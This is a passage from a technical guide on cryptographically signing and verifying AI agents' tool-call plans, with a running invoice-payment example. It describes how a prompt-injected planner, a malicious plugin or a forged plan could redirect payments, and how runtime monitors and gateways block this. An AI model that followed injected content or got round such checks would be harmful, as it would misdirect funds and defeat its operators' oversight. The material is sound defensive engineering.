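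The JWS header names the signature algorithm, and verifiers that relied on it have accepted forgeries. In 2015, Tim McLean showed that several libraries accepted unsigned tokens whose header gave the algorithm as "none". Others, when configured to verify RSA signatures, used the RSA public key as an HMAC key if the header specified HMAC, so anyone who knew the public key could compute a valid tag. The verifier should therefore set the algorithm independently of the header and reject any header that names a different one.

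A header may also contain a web address for fetching the public key. If the verifier follows any address it finds there, an attacker can substitute their own key, as they could when the public key was stored beside the plan.

JWS can be used with canonical JSON. The expired draft *JWS Clear Text JSON Signature Option (JWS/CT)* (Jordan, 2022) leaves the payload out of the signature object and computes it from the canonical form, so the signed plan stays readable.

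COSE does the same job as JWS for CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. It avoids base64, which makes data a third longer, so it suits small devices and queues with tight size limits.

| Format | What the signer signs | Readable in the database? | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical JSON | The canonical form of the parsed plan | Yes | Several programs have to read or reformat the signed plan |
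| DSSE | The type, the lengths and the exact payload | No | Most new systems |
| JWS | The encoded header and payload | No | A partner already uses it |
| COSE | A binary structure with the header and payload | No | Size limits, or devices that already use CBOR |

DSSE is the best default for the invoice plan. It has few options to get wrong, and the verifier checks the signature before parsing the plan as JSON.

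### Signature wrapping

When a signature covers only part of a document, an attacker can sometimes trick the application into using an unsigned part, as in wrapping attacks on XML signatures. An XML signature typically refers to the signed element by an identifier. The verifier searches the document for that identifier and checks the element it finds, but the application may look for the element by its position. The attacker moves the signed element to a place the application ignores and puts a forged one in its old position. The signature is still valid because the verifier checks the genuine element, but the application uses the forged one.

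In 2012, Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues tested 14 systems that used signed XML messages to log people in. They found that 11 were vulnerable to wrapping, which let an attacker log in as someone else.

The same attack works on JSON if a developer copies the design:

```
{
  "plan": {"id": "x9", "amount": "1840.00", "to": "7788"},
  "attachments": [
    {"id": "p1", "amount": "1840.00", "to": "3021"}
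  ],
  "signature": {"signed_id": "p1", "value": "<genuine signature>"}
}
```

The verifier finds `p1` among the attachments and accepts its signature. The executor reads `plan` and pays 7788. Canonical JSON doesn't prevent this, because the canonical form of `p1` is genuine.

The verification function should therefore return the plan it checked, not just "valid" or "invalid". If the executor can get a plan only from that function, it cannot pick up an unsigned one from elsewhere in the document.

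### The fields to bind

The signed payload should include the requester and the date as well as the plan's steps. A signature binds together all the fields it covers, so an attacker cannot combine the plan from one document with the requester or date from another.

| Signed field | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Digest of the user's request | Someone presents the plan to a manager or auditor as the answer to a different request |
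| Principal, the person or account the agent acts for | An attacker changes the requester from a trainee to a clerk who may order payments |
| Agent | A plan from the travel-booking agent passes as one from the invoice agent |
| Intended verifier | An attacker sends a plan signed for the test system to the live payment system |
| Tool names and digests of their definitions | `transfer` now refers to a different service, or reads the amount in another currency |
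| Parameters | The account changes from 3021 to 7788 |
| Step order | The transfer runs before the comparison with the purchase order |
| Policy version | A plan made before the company tightened its payment rules runs under the old ones |
| Nonce | The executor runs the same signed plan twice |
| Expiry | Someone finds a forgotten plan and runs it months later |

Each of these fields helps only if the verifier checks it. The verifier has to compare the expiry with a clock, the intended verifier with its own name, and the policy version with the current one. If it reads only the steps, it will accept an expired plan meant for the test system.

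Ordinary protocols often don't carry the identity of the principal, the person making the request. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, a developer at the data company Eon reports this problem with the protocol her team used between agents. The runtime should take the principal from the user's login session, because a prompt injection could change it if the planner wrote it.

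Requests such as "pay invoice 4471" are easy to guess, so anyone who sees the digest of a request could hash thousands of likely requests until one matches. To prevent this, the company can hash the request together with a random value and store that value with the request. The digest shows which request the planner received, but not whether the plan carries out that request correctly.

A tool's definition should include its name, the meaning of its parameters and the address of the service that runs it. A digest of the definition reveals changes to the definition, but not to the code running at that address.

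### Paying the same invoice twice

The clerk's plan, properly signed, pays 1,840 euros to the right account. Suppose the payload has no nonce. A dishonest supplier has an accomplice who can write to the queue but cannot use the key:

1. The accomplice copies the envelope while it waits on the queue.
2. The executor checks the signature and sends 1,840 euros.
3. The accomplice puts the copy back on the queue.
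4. The executor checks the signature, which is still valid, and sends another 1,840 euros.

The supplier has now received 3,680 euros. No scheme from Ed25519 to ML-DSA prevents this, since the attacker has produced nothing new.

The planning service can prevent a signed plan from being replayed by including a nonce, such as 16 random bytes, in each payload. (This nonce is unrelated to the number k in ECDSA.) The executor records used nonces and refuses any plan that reuses one. If the company really owes the supplier 1,840 euros twice, the second plan gets its own nonce and both payments go through.

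The nonce must be inside the signed payload. If it is in a separate column, the accomplice can replace it. An expiry time alone is not enough, because the accomplice can run the plan many times before it expires. But the expiry time limits how long the executor has to remember each nonce.

Replays also happen by accident. A message broker that gets no confirmation may deliver the same plan again. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires agents to attempt each notification at least once and warns receivers to expect duplicates.

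### Signing revisions

Some plans have to change while they run. Suppose the supplier sends a credit note for 200 euros before the company pays, and the planner lowers the payment to 1,640 euros. The signer can sign the new version as a revision that contains the digest of its predecessor:

revision₁ = (plan number, 1, steps₁)

revision₂ = (plan number, 2, H(revision₁), steps₂)

In general, revision i contains H(revisionᵢ₋₁), and the signer signs each revision separately. An attacker could rebuild the plain hash chain described earlier after an edit, but cannot rebuild this one because every link needs a new signature. The attacker also cannot remove a revision from the middle or insert one from another plan.

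The digest should cover the predecessor's payload but not its signature. If it covered the signature too, an attacker could break the link by swapping an ECDSA signature for its second valid form.

An attacker can still delete the last revision. If revision 2 is gone, the executor finds a valid revision 1 and overpays by 200 euros. The executor needs to get the current revision number from a source the attacker can't change, such as the planning service. It should also reject two different revisions with the same predecessor, in case the signer has signed two competing changes.

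A revision must not repeat work that is already done. If each revision gets a fresh nonce and the executor checks only the nonce, a revision that arrives after the payment would trigger a second payment. The executor should record completed steps by plan number and step number, which stay the same across revisions.

### Signing limits on unknown values

The planner may not know a value when it writes the plan. If the clerk asks the agent to pay whatever invoice 4471 says, the amount becomes available only in step 1. The signer can sign limits on the amount instead:

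```
{"step": 3, "tool": "transfer",
 "fixed": {"currency": "EUR", "to_account_ending": "3021"},
 "limits": {"max_amount": "2000.00", "max_calls": 1}}
```

After reading the invoice, the executor checks the amount against the limit and makes the transfer only if the amount is within the limit. *Signed but Not Safe* uses a similar form for a user's requirements. Each signed requirement pairs a quotation from the request with a condition that ordinary code can check against the final decision. Payment mandates in AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, are another kind of signed permission.

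The limit on the amount determines how much an attacker can gain. If the plan sets a maximum of 2,000 euros and fixes the account, a doctored invoice can add up to 160 euros to the correct amount but cannot send the money elsewhere. Anything known at signing time, such as the account, should stay fixed. The limit on the number of calls matters too, since three transfers of 2,000 euros would each satisfy the maximum.

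The executor has to compare amounts as decimal numbers. Compared as text, "10000.00" comes before "2000.00", and a payment of 10,000 euros would pass.

Limits work poorly for free text, such as the email body in the earlier calendar example, because no simple condition can distinguish an honest summary from one an attacker wrote. For such values, the company can have the signer approve a revision once the text exists, perhaps after a person has read it.

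### When executors see only their own step

A plan may contain information that some executors should not have. Suppose a plan has eight steps, each for an executor at a different company. An executor that receives only its own step can't check a signature on the full plan. A Merkle tree solves this with a single signature by combining the steps' digests in pairs until only one remains.

The signer first hashes each step, then each pair of results:

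aᵢ = H(0 ∥ saltᵢ ∥ stepᵢ) for steps 1 to 8

a₁₂ = H(1 ∥ a₁ ∥ a₂), and likewise a₃₄, a₅₆ and a₇₈

a₁₋₄ = H(1 ∥ a₁₂ ∥ a₃₄), and likewise a₅₋₈

root = H(1 ∥ a₁₋₄ ∥ a₅₋₈)

The signer signs the root together with the plan number, nonce, expiry and other common fields. The executor of step 3 receives its step and salt, the signed root, and three sibling digests: a₄, a₁₂ and a₅₋₈. It then computes:

1. a₃ from its own step and salt
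2. a₃₄ from a₃ and a₄
3. a₁₋₄ from a₁₂ and a₃₄
4. the root from a₁₋₄ and a₅₋₈

If the result equals the signed root, step 3 belongs to the plan. The three sibling digests take 3 × 32 = 96 bytes. Doubling the number of steps adds one digest, so a plan with 1,000 steps needs 10 digests, or 320 bytes.

The salt is a random value that hides the neighbouring steps. Without it, the executor of step 3 could guess the last four digits of the account in step 4 by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and comparing them with a₄. The 0 or 1 byte at the start of each hash input keeps an attacker from presenting a pair of digests as a step. Each step should also include its position in the plan.

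For eight steps with Ed25519, a tree isn't worth the added complexity. The signer could sign each step separately, together with the plan number, the step's position and the total number of steps, and each executor would need only a 64-byte signature. A tree is more useful when signatures are large. Eight ML-DSA-65 signatures take 26,472 bytes, while one signature and eight sets of sibling digests take 4,077, and the signer computes one signature instead of eight.

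Under either method, an executor that sees only step 3 can't tell whether the comparison in step 2 succeeded. It needs a signed result from the previous executor, or a trusted runtime that releases the steps in order.

The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes another way to reveal part of a signed document. It applies the SD-JWT format to the descriptions that agents publish about themselves. In this format, the issuer signs a list of salted digests, and the holder reveals only chosen items. For the eight-step plan, each executor would receive all eight digests, which take 256 bytes before encoding.

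### What A2A signs

Companies that connect agents from different suppliers may use Agent2Agent (A2A), the open protocol whose notification rules came up earlier. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification and lists signed agent cards among its features. An agent card is a public description of an agent that gives its name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the login methods it supports.

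The card matters because other agents rely on it to decide where to send work. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, explains that someone who tampers with a card can redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement. An attacker could have the company's invoice plans sent to their own server.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a publisher signs a card by removing the `signatures` field, converting the rest to canonical JSON and signing the result with JWS. In the specification's example, the signer leaves out one default value, an empty list of extensions, but keeps another, `"streaming": false`, because the publisher set it explicitly. But the numbered steps for signing and checking call only for removing default values, so a verifier that followed them literally could drop `streaming` and reject a genuine card.

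Signing is optional for publishers, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, urges developers to make this check their first security task, but notes that it shows only that the card is intact. The client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

Even careful systems can be vulnerable if signing is optional. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes software that checks where agent cards came from, using signatures made when developers build the agent. In strict mode, the software blocks cards with invalid signatures but accepts cards with none, so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can edit a stored card could delete its signature and alter the rest, unless another check catches the change. A company should reject unsigned cards once all its agents have signed ones.

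A2A has no signatures for the plans themselves. Agents send requests as messages and return results as artifacts, and both consist of parts that hold text, files or data. The specification lists every field of messages, artifacts and parts, and none is for a signature. *Signed but Not Safe*, published in November 2026, likewise found that A2A defines no integrity fields for them. A2A requires encrypted connections, but these leave the plan exposed at each broker or gateway.

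Others are trying to fill the gap. JACS, a software library, wraps A2A artifacts in its own signatures. *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes canonical JSON for the policies, permissions and audit records that agents exchange. Neither is part of the A2A standard, so both sides have to agree to use them.

A company can send signed plans over A2A without waiting for a standard. It can put the whole DSSE envelope in a data part of a message, where the base64 payload stays intact even if A2A software re-encodes the surrounding JSON. It can also declare the envelope as a required extension in its signed agent card, to notify other agents that they must support it. The signed payload should include A2A's task number, because the message's own task field is unsigned and an attacker could otherwise attach the plan to a different task.

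## Controlling who can sign

In many agent systems, the runtime sends whatever the planner writes straight to the signer, which signs it. No scheme from HMAC to ML-DSA protects against this. An attacker who uses a doctored invoice to get 7788 into the plan doesn't need to steal a key, because the company's own key signs the plan.

This doesn't count as a win for the attacker in the forgery game, so a scheme can be unforgeable and still give no protection here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about access tokens: proof that a caller holds a key isn't proof that the language model chose the tool for an authorized purpose.

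### Propose, check, approve, sign

The remedy is to put two decisions between the planner and the key. For the invoice plan, the order is:

1. The planner proposes a plan. It has no password for the signer, so its output is only data.
2. Separate code checks the plan against rules that the planner cannot change.
3. A manager approves the plan if it pays out more than 1,000 euros.
4. The signer, which runs under its own account, signs the bytes that passed both checks.

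The fourth step fails if the signer takes the runtime's word for the other two. If the request merely contains `"approved": true`, an attacker who controls the runtime can add that field. The signer should therefore run the rules itself and verify the manager's own signature:

```
def sign_if_allowed(payload, approval):
    plan = parse_strictly(payload)
    check_rules(plan)
    if total_payments(plan) > Decimal("1000.00"):
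        check_manager_signature(approval, payload)
    return signing_key.sign(dsse_bytes(payload))
```

Each check raises an error if it fails, so the last line runs only if the plan passes every check. The function adds up all the payments because an attacker could otherwise split 1,840 euros into two transfers of 920. The signer also needs a running total for each supplier, to catch an attacker who splits the payment across two plans.

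The rules for this plan can be short:

- The plan contains only the three expected tools, and the comparison with the purchase order comes before the transfer.
- The account matches the company's supplier records, which neither the planner nor the invoice can change.
- The amount is no higher than the one on the purchase order.
- The expiry is at most 24 hours away. Otherwise an attacker with brief access could collect signed plans to use next month.

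Under the second rule, the doctored invoice fails because 7788 isn't the supplier's account. *AgentCap* (2026) similarly has a policy engine, not the agent, sign each permission with Ed25519. Each permission specifies the agent, the action, the resource, an expiry and a maximum number of calls.

### Proving that a plan follows the rules

Such rules are easy to check when a plan has three steps in a fixed order. They are harder to check when the plan branches, for example if the agent should pay, ask for a credit note or reject the invoice depending on the comparison. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks every branch automatically with Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs.

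Soteria's planner writes its plan in a small programming language, as a set of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide which call comes next. Before any tool runs, Dafny tries to prove three properties:

- Tool contracts: every call meets the tool's requirements for its inputs, such as a positive amount.
- Progress: the plan can reach each of its states, and never arrives at a branch where no condition holds.
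- Policy compliance: every path through the plan obeys all the written rules.

A rule for the invoice plan could look like this, if the transfer step also contained the invoice number:

∀ c: transfer. ∃ c′: compare. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.invoice = c.invoice ∧ c′.result = true

The rule requires a successful comparison for the same invoice before every transfer. To check such a rule, Soteria follows each path and logs its calls in order, with their inputs and results. It also records which tool results contributed to each value. One airline rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record. A similar rule could require the account number to come from the supplier records, and so reject any plan that contains 7788 as a fixed value.

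If a proof fails, the planner receives the rule that the plan broke and tries again, up to eight times in the experiments. The experiments covered 207 tasks in airline service, retail orders and file handling, with four models. Soteria broke no rules, while each alternative broke rules in at least 7 percent of tasks. On average, Soteria also completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 56 percent for the best alternative.

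Most of the reduction in violations came from a monitor that checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. The table shows the violations in the 50 airline tasks as parts were added one by one.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A plan without proofs | 13 | 27 |
| Proofs added | 10 | 24 |
| Reusable, already proven sub-plans added | 12 | 22 |
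| Monitor added | 0 | 0 |

The proofs alone achieved little for two reasons. The executor was a language model that could depart from the plan, and when the retries ran out, Soteria continued with a plan it had only partly verified. A company that signs plans can avoid both problems by using plain code as the executor and refusing to sign any plan that fails a proof. Sub-plans make refusing such plans practical, because 65 of 68 plans passed every proof with sub-plans, compared with only 38 of 60 without them.

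The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The tests also involved no attacker. Soteria can't detect a violation of a rule that nobody wrote, and its proofs assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe. But writing the 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks took only a few hours, which is little work when the agent can spend money.

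### Where to keep the key

These checks don't help if an attacker can use the key directly. If a malicious plugin runs inside the agent's process, what it can do depends on where the company keeps the key.

| Place for the key | Can the plugin copy the key? | What the plugin can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime process | Yes | Sign any plan, on any computer, until the verifiers stop accepting the key |
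| A separate signing service | No | Submit plans and receive signatures on those that pass the checks |
| A cloud key service or hardware security module | No | Sign any plan if the runtime's account may use the key |
| A trusted execution environment | No | Submit plans to the code inside it |
| A person's hardware key | No | Request approvals and try to mislead the person about them |

The runtime process is the worst place to keep a signing key, yet agents commonly keep their secrets there or in files that the process can read. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five recent incidents. In one, the 2025 Nx attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there to search for them.

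A separate signing service can run the function shown above. The service needs its own account, preferably on its own machine, because if it shared the agent's account, other programs under that account may be able to read the service's files or memory.

A hardware security module is a device that uses keys without releasing them, and cloud key services do the same over a network. These services often receive only the plan's digest, so they can't check whether the plan contains 3021 or 7788. They control which accounts may sign, but the caller chooses what to sign. If the runtime's account has permission to sign, the plugin can sign anything while it runs there, and the hardware only prevents it from copying the key. The company should give that permission only to the signing service.

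A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It can also prove to others which code it is running, which is called attestation. This helps protect a signing service from an administrator who could otherwise read its memory. It doesn't help against the doctored invoice, because a planner running inside the protected area still takes the invoice as input, and the attestation stays correct while the planner writes 7788.

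Ganesan's design combines several of these places. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs only for processes that it started. Its signing is also limited by a mandate, a list of permitted services and actions that a person has signed with a passkey (the kind of key that replaces passwords). The design grades key protection from level 0, for keys in ordinary software, to level 3, for an environment that isolates both the keys and the agent. A service can then require, for example, level 2 protection and a person's approval before an agent publishes software.

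Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, so malware on the same machine might impersonate the agent. Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the system, so its protection is untested.

### What Bybit's approvers signed

A hardware key protects a payment only if its owner knows what the key is signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The wallet required three people to sign each transaction, and the thieves obtained valid signatures from all three.

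The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer on the website of Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the wallet software. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain what happened from the attackers' code. The attackers had taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and planted JavaScript in the website. It left other customers alone, but when one of Bybit's signers approved a transaction, it did the following:

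1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer intended to approve.
2. It replaced that transaction with the attackers' own and sent it to the signer's wallet for signing.
3. It put the original transaction back on the website, together with the signature on the attackers' version.

The attackers' transaction made the wallet run code that changed the address where the wallet looks up its own program. The transaction itself transferred no money, but from then on the wallet ran the attackers' program, which let them empty it.

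Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw the correct address on the web page, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains that the signers' hardware wallets received the malicious version. This was hard to notice because the two signing requests, which Rivas and colleagues recreated, differ in a few fields and contain long strings of unreadable data. One field showed an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

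Bybit (2025) stated that two outside firms found no sign of an intrusion into Bybit's systems. If so, the attackers needed to compromise only the supplier's web page. All three approvers relied on that page, so their approvals gave less protection than three independent checks would have.

The clerk's manager could make the same mistake if the approval page shows 1,840 euros going to account 3021 while the hardware key receives the digest of a plan that pays account 7788. Keeping the company's own copy of the plan, as recommended earlier for the approval page, doesn't help if the page shows the manager a different plan from the one they are signing.

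It would help to check the rules on the exact bytes that the manager signed, as the signing function does, so that the plan with 7788 fails despite the valid approval. Rivas and colleagues likewise suggest that an internal service with fixed rules might have stopped the Bybit theft. It would also help to show the plan on a second device that reads the signed bytes itself and displays the amount and account in plain words. An ordinary USB security key can't do this because it has no screen.

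In Ganesan's design, the approver receives a summary of one action on their own device, and their signature covers only that action. The attacker must not be able to tamper with the software that writes the summary, or the summary could mislead the approver as Safe{Wallet}'s page did. Ganesan also warns that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, so the company should ask for approval only of actions with serious effects.

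### Requiring two of three signers

The company may not want any machine or person to sign alone. It can require two separate signatures or use a threshold scheme, in which several signers each hold a share of one private key. FROST, a threshold scheme that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures.

To let any two of three signers sign, FROST encodes the private key s in a line, f(x) = s + a · x mod L, where a is random. Each signer receives one of the shares f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two shares determine the line and therefore s, but a single share is consistent with every possible s and so reveals nothing about it.

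As an example with small numbers, let L = 101, s = 37 and a = 20. The shares are 57, 77 and 97. The first and second shares give 2 × 57 − 77 = 37, and the second and third give 3 × 77 − 2 × 97 = 37. The multipliers depend only on which two signers take part.

The signers never actually put the key together. If the first two want to sign plan p, their multipliers are λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = −1, and they proceed as follows:

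1. Each signer i chooses two secret random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the other the points Dᵢ = [dᵢ]B and Eᵢ = [eᵢ]B.
2. Both hash the plan and all four points, together with each signer's number, to get the values ρ₁ and ρ₂. These tie the random numbers to this plan, so that an attacker cannot mix pieces from several signing sessions.
3. Both compute R = D₁ + [ρ₁]E₁ + D₂ + [ρ₂]E₂ and h = SHA-512(R ∥ A ∥ p) mod L, where A is the shared public key.
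4. Each computes zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ · eᵢ + h · λᵢ · f(i) mod L.
5. They add the results to get S = z₁ + z₂ mod L. The signature is R and S.

Because λ₁ · f(1) + λ₂ · f(2) = s, the sum has the form S = r + h · s, as in ordinary Ed25519. A verifier can't tell that two parties made the signature. The signers must never reuse dᵢ and eᵢ, since doing so could reveal their shares, much as a repeated k reveals an ECDSA key.

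| | FROST | Two separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Size with Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 128 bytes |
| What the verifier holds | One public key | Three public keys and the rule that two different ones must sign |
| Shows who approved | No | Yes |
| Signing | The two signers exchange values | Each signs alone, at any time |
| Works with ordinary hardware keys | Rarely | Yes |

For the invoice plan, separate signatures from the planning service and the manager are better than a single FROST signature, because an auditor can see who approved the payment. The DSSE envelope can hold both signatures. The verifier has to count different keys, because two signatures from one key represent only one approval. FROST is more useful when a partner's system accepts only one signature, or when the company wants to keep signing after it loses one key share.

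With either method, each signer has to check the plan independently. If the second signer is a program that signs whatever the first one sends, an attacker needs to deceive only the first. Bybit's wallet collected separate signatures. Using FROST instead would not have prevented the theft, because all the signers approved the wrong transaction.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

When one agent hands part of a task to another, the last agent in the chain may have to show that a person authorized the work. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries a delegation chain others can verify cryptographically. Several proposals try to provide one.

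*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) extends the JSON Web Token, a signed statement that services commonly use to decide what a caller may do. When an agent needs to call a service, a small library in its process hashes the agent's prompt, tools and configuration and sends the hash to an authorization server. If the agent and the current step match a registered workflow, the server issues a token for that one task. A signed delegation statement names the agent that may carry out the task, and each agent has its own key, so another agent in the same process can't use the token.

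If an attacker rewrites the payment agent's prompt, the checksum no longer matches and the agent gets no token. A doctored invoice doesn't change the checksum, because the invoice isn't part of the prompt or configuration, so the approved workflow has to limit the damage. The scheme also depends on the library, which Goswami treats as tamper-proof even though it runs inside the agent's process, where the malicious plugin would run too. Goswami offers attestation as an optional safeguard and reports that a prototype blocked every attack request in its tests. The proposal has since become an individual draft at the IETF, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026).

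Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, concentrates on a record of who delegated what. The first signature covers the person, the purpose and limits they approved, and the session. Each agent then adds a hop, a short entry that describes what it intends to do:

σ₀ = Sign(header, person, scope)

σᵢ = Sign(σ₀, hop₁, σ₁, …, hopᵢ₋₁, σᵢ₋₁, hopᵢ)

Each signature covers everything before it, so nobody without the key can change an earlier hop or insert one. But an agent can drop hops from the end without invalidating the rest, just as an attacker could delete the last revision of a plan. A verifier needs only a public key, the session number and the time.

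The current version also signs every hop with the issuer's key instead of the agents' own. Dalugoda acknowledges that this shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that a particular agent made it. If the company tried to fix this by giving each agent a copy of the key, any of them could forge the manager's approval. HDP also doesn't enforce the limits it records. If the clerk approved one payment of 1,840 euros and an agent makes two, the token shows the discrepancy but doesn't prevent the second payment.

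To enforce limits along a chain, each step should pass on no more authority than it received. *AgentCap* states this as conditions on a child permission, marked with a prime:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Each delegation keeps the same action a and resource r. The number of calls b and the expiry e cannot increase, and the number of further delegations d must fall each time, so the chain ends. If the planning service may make three transfers to account 3021 before 18:00, it can let the payment agent make one before noon. The conditions compare each child only with its parent, so two agents with three transfers each could make six. The company therefore also has to count calls across all the children.

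### Expiry, rotation and revocation

The company should plan to replace its signing keys, however well it guards them. Rotation means changing to a new key on a schedule. Dalugoda's procedure gives the new key a new identifier and keeps the old public key in the verifiers' list until everything signed with the old private key has expired. If the planning service switches keys at noon on 1 February and its plans expire after 24 hours, verifiers accept both keys until noon on 2 February.

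After a key is stolen, the verifiers have to reject it at once, with no overlap between the old key and the new one. The planning service then has to sign the waiting plans again from its own copies. The date inside a plan doesn't show whether the plan is safe, because a thief can write any date before signing.

Revoking a key or permission means telling verifiers to stop trusting it before it expires, so it works only if they receive the message. If they fetch the list of revoked keys once an hour, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to an hour after it is revoked. HDP relies on expiry instead of such lists so that verifiers can work offline. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, though Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

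Short-lived certificates apply the same idea to keys. A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name for a limited time. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give each running program such a certificate and renew it automatically. Red Hat's system for agent cards uses Sigstore. An automated build job proves its identity, receives a certificate valid for minutes, signs the card, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

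An attacker then has no stored key to steal, but can still sign by taking over the build job and requesting a new certificate. If the planning service signs the invoice plan in the evening, a ten-minute certificate will have expired by morning. The verifier then needs either a trustworthy record that the signature existed before the certificate expired, such as an entry in Sigstore's log, or a certificate that lasts as long as the plan.

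### Whether keys are too much trouble

Lun and colleagues, who proposed voting over several routes, object that signatures require companies to provide, store and rotate private keys inside agent frameworks. They consider this a poor fit for systems whose components tend to leak context.

A private key that the model or its process can read can leak, but neither the planner nor the executor needs that key. The signer can run elsewhere, and the executor needs only the public key, which can leak without harm. If the planner revealed its entire context, it would expose the plan but not the key needed to sign another.

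Agent systems also already manage secrets. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 88 percent required credentials. Keeping one signing key in a separate service adds little to that work, and automating certificates can handle much of the rotation.

The objection is stronger when many independent organisations exchange plans. Each has to learn the others' public keys, decide which to trust and find out when they are replaced. Red Hat reports that most teams faced with the burden of managing keys don't sign their software. Similarly, Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests.

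Lun and colleagues concede that signatures give stronger protection, and they did not test their method against signatures. Voting also takes administrative work, because someone has to keep the routes independent. A company that runs its own planner and executors has little reason to avoid keys. Voting may be easier to start with for a loose network of organisations that have no common way to verify one another's keys.

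## Checking the signature when the agent acts

The planning service has signed the invoice plan, and the next morning the executor requests a transfer of 1,840 euros. The signature protects the money only if a program checks it at that moment and can block the transfer. That program should be a tool gateway, a small service that every tool call must pass through. With each call, the executor sends the gateway the signed envelope and the number of the step to run.

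### The check, step by step

For each call, the gateway should do the following:

1. Take the public key and the signature algorithm from its own configuration. If it takes them from the message, an attacker can sign a plan with their own key and enclose the matching public key, or name "none" as the algorithm and send no signature at all.
2. Verify the signature over the exact bytes that arrived. Without this step, anyone who can write to the plan store can change 3021 to 7788.
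3. Parse those bytes and nothing else. If the gateway reads the steps from a readable copy stored beside the envelope, an attacker can edit the copy.
4. Check that the plan names this gateway as its verifier, has not expired and follows the current policy. Otherwise an attacker can send a plan for the test system to the live one, or bring back a plan from before the company tightened its rules.
5. Compare the requested call with the signed step, and check that the earlier steps succeeded. Otherwise a hijacked executor can present the genuine plan and ask for a transfer to 7788, or skip the comparison with the purchase order.
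6. Record the plan's nonce and the step number in one atomic operation, meaning one that no other program can interrupt. Otherwise two copies of the plan that arrive together can both lead to a payment.
7. Refuse the call if any step fails or cannot finish. Otherwise an attacker can delete the signature, or overload the database of nonces until the gateway goes ahead without it.

In pseudocode:

```
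def run_call(envelope, call):
    payload = decode_base64(envelope["payload"])
    verify_ed25519(PLANNER_KEY, dsse_bytes(PLAN_TYPE, payload),
                   envelope["signatures"])
    plan = parse_strictly(payload)
    require(plan["verifier"] == "payments-live")
    require(clock() < plan["expires"])
    require(plan["policy"] == current_policy())
    step = find_step(plan, call["step"])
    require(call["tool"] == step["tool"])
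    require(call["args"] == step["args"])
    require(earlier_steps_succeeded(plan, step))
    claim_once(plan["nonce"], step["step"])
    return call_tool(step["tool"], step["args"])
```

Each check raises an error if it fails, so only a call that passes all of them reaches the last line. The gateway records the nonce after confirming that the call matches the plan, because a mismatched call could otherwise use up the step and block the genuine payment. For payments above 1,000 euros, the gateway should also check the manager's signature on the same payload, so that a thief who steals the planning service's key can't release the money with that key alone.

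After a refusal, the gateway should alert a person instead of asking the planner to try again. In *SPA*, a failed check ends the user's query, and the planner never receives the result. This prevents the planner from using the checker's feedback to revise an unsafe plan until it passes.

### Keys and algorithms in the message

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of decisions about agents' tool calls. The proposal, known as Acta receipts, is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard. It forbids verifiers from accepting a key that arrives inside the message unless a trusted source separately vouches for that key. Farley calls a signature that verifies under the attacker's own key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. He added the rule after a public test exposed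 the gap in an earlier version.

Letting the message choose the algorithm allows an attack called algorithm confusion. The standard for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) allows the algorithm "none" for tokens protected in some other way. Libraries that took the algorithm from the token's header accepted both unsigned tokens and forgeries made with a public key.

At first sight, Farley's draft repeats this mistake. It tells verifiers to use the algorithm that the receipt declares, and the signature doesn't cover that declaration. The purpose is to let one chain of receipts contain both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 signatures. A verifier can support both safely if it stores the algorithm with each key:

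```
KEYS = {
  "planner-2026": ("Ed25519",   <public key>),
  "archive-2026": ("ML-DSA-65", <public key>)
}
```

The gateway looks up `planner-2026`, finds an Ed25519 key, and rejects the message if it declares any other algorithm. No entry has "none" as its algorithm, so an unsigned plan always fails.

### Verifying one copy and paying from another

Suppose the executor does its own checking with these two lines:

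```
if signature_is_valid(store.read("plan-88")):
    execute(store.read("plan-88"))
```

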